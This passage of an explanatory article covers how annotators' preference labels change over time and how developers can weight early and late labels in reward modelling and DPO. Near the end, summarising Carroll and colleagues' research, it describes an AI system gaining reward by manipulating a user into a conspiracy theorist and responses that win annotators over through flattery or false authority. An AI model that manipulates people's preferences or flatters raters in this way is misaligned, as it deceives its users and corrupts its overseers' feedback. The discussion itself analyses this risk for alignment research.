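For a suspected misreading, they can reword the question. An annotator might judge which answer is more helpful on one day and which she would rather have received on another. Some labels will change by chance, so the developer also needs to know how often she repeats her labels when the wording stays the same. Let A be her agreement with the same wording and B her agreement across the two wordings. If she is equally reliable on all pairs under both, the share of pairs on which the wording changes her usual choice is:

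(A − B) / (2A − 1)

If A is 90% and B is 74%, the share is 20%. The share does not show which wording is closer to what the developer wants, but reading those pairs should help determine that.

Swapping the positions of the options, as the kidney studies did, can expose cues that annotators don't know they use and so wouldn't mention if asked for their reasons. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

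The order of the whole sequence matters too. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students wanted an average of $5.16 to listen to a ten-minute noise if it came first and $7.15 if it came after shorter ones. The test for criteria that form during labeling, which randomizes the examples annotators see first, would also reveal an effect like this.

Later behavior can provide evidence that does not depend on how anyone phrased a question. For example, a programmer may say she prefers one piece of code but end up rewriting most of it. But people can also settle into a habit before they have tried the alternatives. A user who keeps asking for short answers may never have seen a good long one, so the system would occasionally need to offer one to find out whether the user prefers it.

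Finally, developers can ask people how satisfied they are after they have used a response. The fairest test would randomly give some people the response that annotators preferred and others the response that annotators rejected, then ask both groups whether it helped, for example whether a recipe worked or an explanation helped them pass an exam. If the preferred responses do no better, the annotators probably preferred something that matters only while reading. The test is slow, and it works only when people can tell whether the response helped. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may be satisfied with it for 20 years, so it is better to have an expert check answers to questions like that.

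## How much weight early and late judgments should get

Validity checks are slow, so developers usually have to train on labels that annotators gave over several weeks. If the early and late labels disagree, how much developers should rely on each depends on why the labels changed.

### A choice model that varies with time

The Bradley-Terry model can represent the main reasons if each part of it can change over time:

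P(A over B at time t) = σ(β(t) × (r(A, t) − r(B, t)) + b(t))

The noise scale β(t) measures how reliably the annotator's choices follow her values at time t, and r(A, t) and r(B, t) are how much she values the two responses at that time. The bias term b(t) covers anything else that pushes her toward A, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. A standard reward model fixes β at 1 and b at 0, and keeps each response's score constant over time.

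| Why labels change | What changes in the model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Practice reduces noise | β rises | Keep early labels but count them less |
| Tastes change | r changes | Decide whose preferences, at what time, are the target |
| Annotators learn a rubric | r moves toward the rubric | Favor late labels to measure the rubric, early ones to measure untutored preferences |
| Annotators tire | β falls, or b moves away from zero | Count late labels less, and correct for any bias |

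### When practice reduces noise

Suppose A is better than B by 1, and practice raises an annotator's noise scale from 0.5 to 1.5. She then chooses A 62% of the time at first and 82% of the time later. Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about the difference in value by its Fisher information:

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that she chooses A. The information in a label rises with β, because a higher β means her choices follow her values more closely, and falls as p approaches 0 or 1, because a nearly certain choice reveals little. It is 0.059 for an early label and 0.336 for a late one, so an early label is worth about a sixth of a late one. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.2, a developer would need about 75 late labels or 425 early ones.

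The ratio depends on the pair. For a near-tie, an early label is worth a ninth of a late one. But if A is better by 3, the experienced annotator picks it 99% of the time, so her labels show clearly that A is better but little about how much better. An early label is then worth about one and a half late ones.

It is better to include β(t), the labeler's consistency at time t, in the reward model than to discount all early labels by the same amount. During training, each label changes the estimated difference in reward between A and B in proportion to β(t) × (label − p), where the label is 1 for A and 0 for B, and p is the predicted probability that the labeler chooses A. Noisy labels already have less influence, so the developer should not discount them again.

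Discounting early labels also fails to correct the scores. If β stays fixed at 1, a pair that annotators labeled only in the early period appears to differ by 0.5, and an identical pair labeled only in the late period by 1.5. Giving all the early labels half weight leaves the best fit for the early pair at 0.5.

Kingsley estimated that most of the noise disappeared within ten choices. If annotators behave similarly, "early" may mean the first few dozen labels on a new task rather than the first month of a contract.

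### When tastes change or annotators learn a rubric

If an annotator favors chatty answers 70% of the time in the first week and 40% in the last, averaging the two gives 55%, which describes neither week. The developer has to choose a target. If the target is the annotator's current taste, the early labels are biased evidence, but they may still be useful when there are few late labels.

Suppose the developer estimates the share of chatty choices separately from early and late labels, and her true share has changed by δ between the two periods. The weight on the early estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is:

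V(late) / (V(late) + V(early) + δ²)

V is the variance of each estimate due to chance. If each period has 100 labels and the share is near 50% and has changed by 5 percentage points, the early estimate should get a third of the weight. With 1,000 labels from each period, it should get only 8%. Old labels should count for less as new ones accumulate, even if her taste has changed only slightly.

Feedback can change labels in a similar way. Suppose an annotator's choices reflect a mixture of her own preference and the rubric:

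value at time t = (1 − λ(t)) × own value + λ(t) × rubric score

The labeler rates a warm answer 1 point higher than a curt one, but the warm answer scores 1 point lower under the rubric. With β at 1, she chooses the warm answer 65% of the time when λ, the weight on the rubric, is 0.2 and 35% of the time when it is 0.8. Her late labels therefore measure the rubric better but her own preference worse.

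A developer who hired her to apply company policy should favor the late labels, while one who wants to know what users like should favor the early ones, even if they are noisier. In this example, though, the rubric already affects the early labels. Developers who might need preferences unshaped by feedback should collect some labels before the first feedback round, because they cannot recover those preferences afterward.

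### When annotators tire

Fatigue can have large effects within a single day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and her colleagues also found that a small minority of the annotators of CIFAR-10H, an image dataset, passed its attention checks but likewise became less accurate. The accuracy of these nine annotators fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second.

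If fatigue only adds noise, the developer can lower β for tired annotators. But rest reduces fatigue, so β should depend on hours into a shift as well as weeks into a contract. An annotator's last label on Monday may be worse than her first on Friday, and a weight based only on the date would not account for this.

Discounting late labels is less effective if fatigue or strain pushes choices in one direction. Suppose rested annotators choose the more comforting response 50% of the time and strained ones 60%. With equal numbers of labels, the average is 55%. Giving the late labels half weight only reduces the average to 53.3%. To remove the bias, the developer has to estimate its size, for example by having rested and strained annotators judge the same pairs.

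According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, such effects average out when they vary independently around a stable preference, but not when they persist in one direction. Shared conditions also reduce precision, because they make annotators' errors correlated. If the errors of n annotators have a correlation of ρ, their labels together are about as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent labels. With 100 annotators and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 17 independent labels.

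### Telling the causes apart

A developer choosing among these remedies needs to know which part of the model changed, but can't learn this from comparisons alone, because they determine only the product of β and the difference in value. Someone who chooses A 82% of the time may have a β of 1.5 and a difference of 1, or a β of 0.5 and a difference of 3. Choices can also become more decisive because the later pairs are easier.

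Randomizing the order of the pairs for each annotator rules out the last explanation, because early and late pairs are then equally difficult on average. This works only if all the pairs exist at the start. When new responses arrive during the project, the developer can mix a fixed set of old pairs, called anchor items, into every batch.

One anchor is not enough. In the following example, A is the more comforting response in all three pairs, and the figures are the share of choices for A:

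| Anchor pair | Early | Late, if noise fell | Late, if a bias toward comfort appeared | Late, if tastes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 62% | 82% | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 18% | 50% | 38% |

The first pair changes by the same amount under all three explanations. The other two pairs distinguish the explanations, because less noise moves every pair away from 50%, a bias moves every pair toward A, and a change in taste can reorder the pairs.

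Measuring such changes takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 82%, a developer needs about 80 labels per period. A rise from 56% to 68% requires about 250 per period for the same chance. No one can judge the same pair that often without remembering it, so the developer has to pool labels from different annotators. For each anchor, a random half of the annotators could judge it early and the other half late, so that nobody sees it twice.

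Anchors still cannot show whether a labeler's judgments are less noisy or she cares more about everything, but this difference does not affect which of two responses she prefers. For qualities like tone, there are also few items of known value to calibrate against.

Anchors also cannot show whether a growing preference for comforting answers is a bias or a change of mind, because both affect choices in the same way. If the preference disappears after a week's rest, strain is the more likely cause.

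In the kidney transplant study by Keswani and colleagues, the 196 participants who answered repeated questions most consistently tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and stopped considering everything, or they may have worked out which features mattered. Their early answers are the better guide in the first case, and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can rarely tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, and that they also need to collect people's reasons.

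Unexplained changes also make people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both of the study's measures than for those stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions participants had answered since the training data.

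### Tracking annotators' accuracy

Where a task has right answers, researchers can estimate each annotator's reliability as it changes. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) does this with a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses about each annotator's current accuracy. After each label, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the evidence, then shifts them all slightly in case the annotator's accuracy has changed. It uses the resulting estimates to choose whom to ask next.

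This produced more accurate labels than asking every annotator and taking the majority vote. It also tracked annotators' accuracy well without an answer key. However, the tests used only simulated annotators, according to *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014).

Donmez and colleagues' method treats accuracy as a random walk, which has no tendency to settle at any level. Jung and colleagues use a more general model:

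x(t) = c + φ × x(t − 1) + random change

The probability that the worker's next label is correct is σ(x(t)). The constant c pushes x up or down, and φ measures how strongly x depends on its previous value. With c = 0 and φ = 1, the model is a random walk. If we ignore the random changes, c = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and a starting x of −1 give an expected accuracy of 27% at first, about 58% after ten labels and eventually 73%. Two workers who have each been right half the time can therefore get different predictions if one was right mostly early and the other mostly late.

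The researchers tested the model on real changes in accuracy, using labels from more than 60 crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The workers averaged 163 labels each. After a worker's first ten labels, the model predicted whether each later label would be correct. For all but seven workers, its probabilities predicted this better than the worker's average accuracy up to that point. Its predictions were right 65% of the time overall, and 82% when it could skip low-confidence predictions.

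Such a model needs information on whether earlier labels were correct. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease compare two uses for a small number of expert answers, training the model at the start and updating it periodically. Periodic checks are more useful when reliability may change, because checks that stop after the first week cannot reveal fatigue in the fourth.

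Mou and colleagues apply the same idea to learning to defer, in which an AI system decides whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. Their system passes a question to the expert when it estimates that the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right at that moment. A neural network makes the estimate from the question's content, the order of the questions and the expert's recent record.

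Most of the tests used simulated experts. In one, the expert's accuracy followed curves from three real CIFAR-10H annotators, and the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar (0.8 to 3.8 points), though the smallest was not statistically significant. In a hate speech test with made-up accuracy patterns, the gain was 0.9 points for an expert who improved with practice and 1.3 points for one who warmed up and then tired.

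Most of the benefit in the image test came from learning the usual pattern over time. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, although this information mattered more when an expert departed from that pattern. If annotators are similar, a developer could set most weights from the workforce's typical learning curve and monitor individuals for exceptions.

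The system can check an expert only on the questions it sends them, so if it rarely defers, it may not detect when an expert's performance recovers. A developer who stops sending work to annotators after a bad first week has the same problem.

A single reliability figure per person may also be too simple. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test in which three experts' strengths gradually shift from some categories of a text dataset to others. An annotator might likewise improve at judging code while becoming careless about poems, so the developer would need separate weights for that person's judgments of code and of poems.

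All these methods measure accuracy against a right answer. For matters of taste, a developer could instead weight annotators by how often they give the same label when asked again, but this would give full weight to someone who consistently misreads the question.

### Discounting old preferences

Other methods assume that preferences themselves change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each label's contribution to training by:

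γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is when the annotator gave the label, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95 and there are 100 past time steps, a label from the most recent step gets full weight, one from step 50 gets 8% of that weight, and one from the first step gets 0.6%.

This discount is much steeper than falling noise would justify in the example above, where an early label was worth a sixth of a late one. If preferences had not changed, the weighted data would be worth only about 39 of the 100 steps. The method still matched ordinary DPO in a test where preferences did not change, perhaps because there was plenty of training data.

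All the changes in the tests were simulated. In one dataset, the researchers gradually shifted opinions on global issues from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In another dataset, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the late labels. The new method's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when most preferences changed shortly before the end.

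The tests made the method's task easier in two ways. For one dataset with a sudden change, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, a date a developer would not normally know. They also counted the final preferences as correct in every test. If annotators had become tired, the method would have learned tired people's preferences and scored well on labels from other tired people.

Discounting by age also discards information about preferences that have not changed. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to concise ones probably still wants them to be accurate. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose forgetting selectively. Their system predicts how a user will rate the response it chooses, then compares the prediction with the actual rating. If the error is larger than that user's recent average, the system becomes less certain about the features of that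 response and explores alternatives, while staying confident about everything else.

They tested this on PRISM's ratings from 1,500 people but simulated the changes in preference. With moderate changes, the system scored 4.0 points higher than one that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. It beat methods that discounted or dropped all old data by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as simple selection.

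However, a large error can also come from a careless rating. The running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so the system reacts almost immediately to both real changes and careless ratings. This matters for PRISM because Ghafouri and colleagues found that its participants often scored similar responses quite differently. The good results with stable preferences suggest that false alarms do little harm in this setting, where the system can try another response and get a new rating. A developer with a fixed set of old labels cannot collect new ratings to correct such mistakes.

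*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses a different kind of drift. When people score an AI system's behavior while watching it, they may become stricter over time, so a 6 from the first minute may not mean the same as a 6 from the tenth. The method therefore turns scores into preferences by comparing only scores given close together in time, and it ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Annotators who compare two responses side by side already avoid much of this problem, because a stricter standard applies to both responses.

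### Whether to discard warm-up labels

Discarding early labels is the simplest form of discounting, and buyers of preference data already discard more from early batches. If noise is the only problem, discarding early labels only loses information. In the example with noise scales of 0.5 and 1.5, the early labels provide 15% of the information if they make up half the data, and 4% if they make up a fifth. Discarding the first ten labels from an annotator who will produce thousands loses almost no information, but discarding her first week may lose a lot.

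Simulations by Son and colleagues also give some support to discounting older labels rather than discarding them. A version of DPO that used only recent labels eventually reached about the same accuracy as their method, but needed more training steps. The researchers attribute the difference to the information that remains in older labels.

The case for discarding labels is stronger when annotators misunderstood the task. If they misread an instruction and chose the longer response for that reason, for example, their labels don't measure the preference the developer asked about, and the developer may not know enough about the error to correct for it. Relabeling a sample of the early pairs can show whether this happened, because most of the changed labels would then switch to the shorter response.

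Even then, the developer should archive the early labels with their dates. They may be the only record of what annotators preferred before feedback, or the only labels on topics that came up early in the project. To check whether the early labels help, a developer can train one model with them and one without. The test labels must come from the period whose preferences the model is meant to learn, because a model trained on late labels tends to score better on late test labels.

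### Whose preferences to serve

Even if a developer knew exactly how and why an annotator's preferences had changed, someone would still have to decide which preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food, and the assistant cannot satisfy both requests.

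An AI system that aims to satisfy people's later preferences has an incentive to change them, so later judgments shouldn't automatically get more weight, even though people learn from experience. For example, suppose a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he values each further step at +100. If the system adds up his evaluations at each moment and looks at least three steps ahead, it gets a higher total by converting him, even though he initially objects.

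Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a problem with each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Argument for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Judgment improves with hindsight | Rewards any manipulation that works |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove the reason to influence them | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
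| The person as they would have become without the AI | Allows natural change | Gives up on the AI helping them improve further |
| The person at each moment, with no AI influence on preferences allowed | Rules out manipulation | May leave the AI unable to do anything useful |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Removes long-term schemes | Tricks with an immediate payoff, such as clickbait, remain |
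| One privileged version of the person | Works if the choice is right | Someone has to make that choice |
| Every version, each of whom must be no worse off than without the AI | Harms no version of the person | Doing nothing may be the only option |

They compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, because annotators judge responses after reading them. A response that wins over the annotator with flattery or false authority gets a good label.

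Training only on the latest labels also favors the annotator's later views over her earlier ones, and training only on first-week labels does the reverse. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, but acknowledge that the finished model will reflect past preferences by the time people use it.

As the fourth row suggests, the late labels of a group that practices without feedback can also be used to estimate how preferences would have changed without the developer's influence. If annotators who received feedback give different late labels, that does not show that the corrections were illegitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical description can fit both welcome and unwelcome influence.

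A later label isn't necessarily better informed than an early one, because annotators rarely follow the advice they compare. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that on-the-spot judgments can mislead when the consequences only appear later.

A general-purpose assistant is usually trained to match its users' preferences, so the annotator's early and late labels matter mainly as evidence of what those users prefer. After reading 5,000 answers, she may hate a stock phrase that someone who reads ten answers a week would not notice. Her late labels would then reflect her own current taste accurately but describe occasional users' preferences badly, though they might describe heavy users' preferences well. A developer could test this by asking both kinds of users to judge the anchor pairs, and could then give more weight to whichever period's labels better match the judgments of the people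 the assistant will serve.
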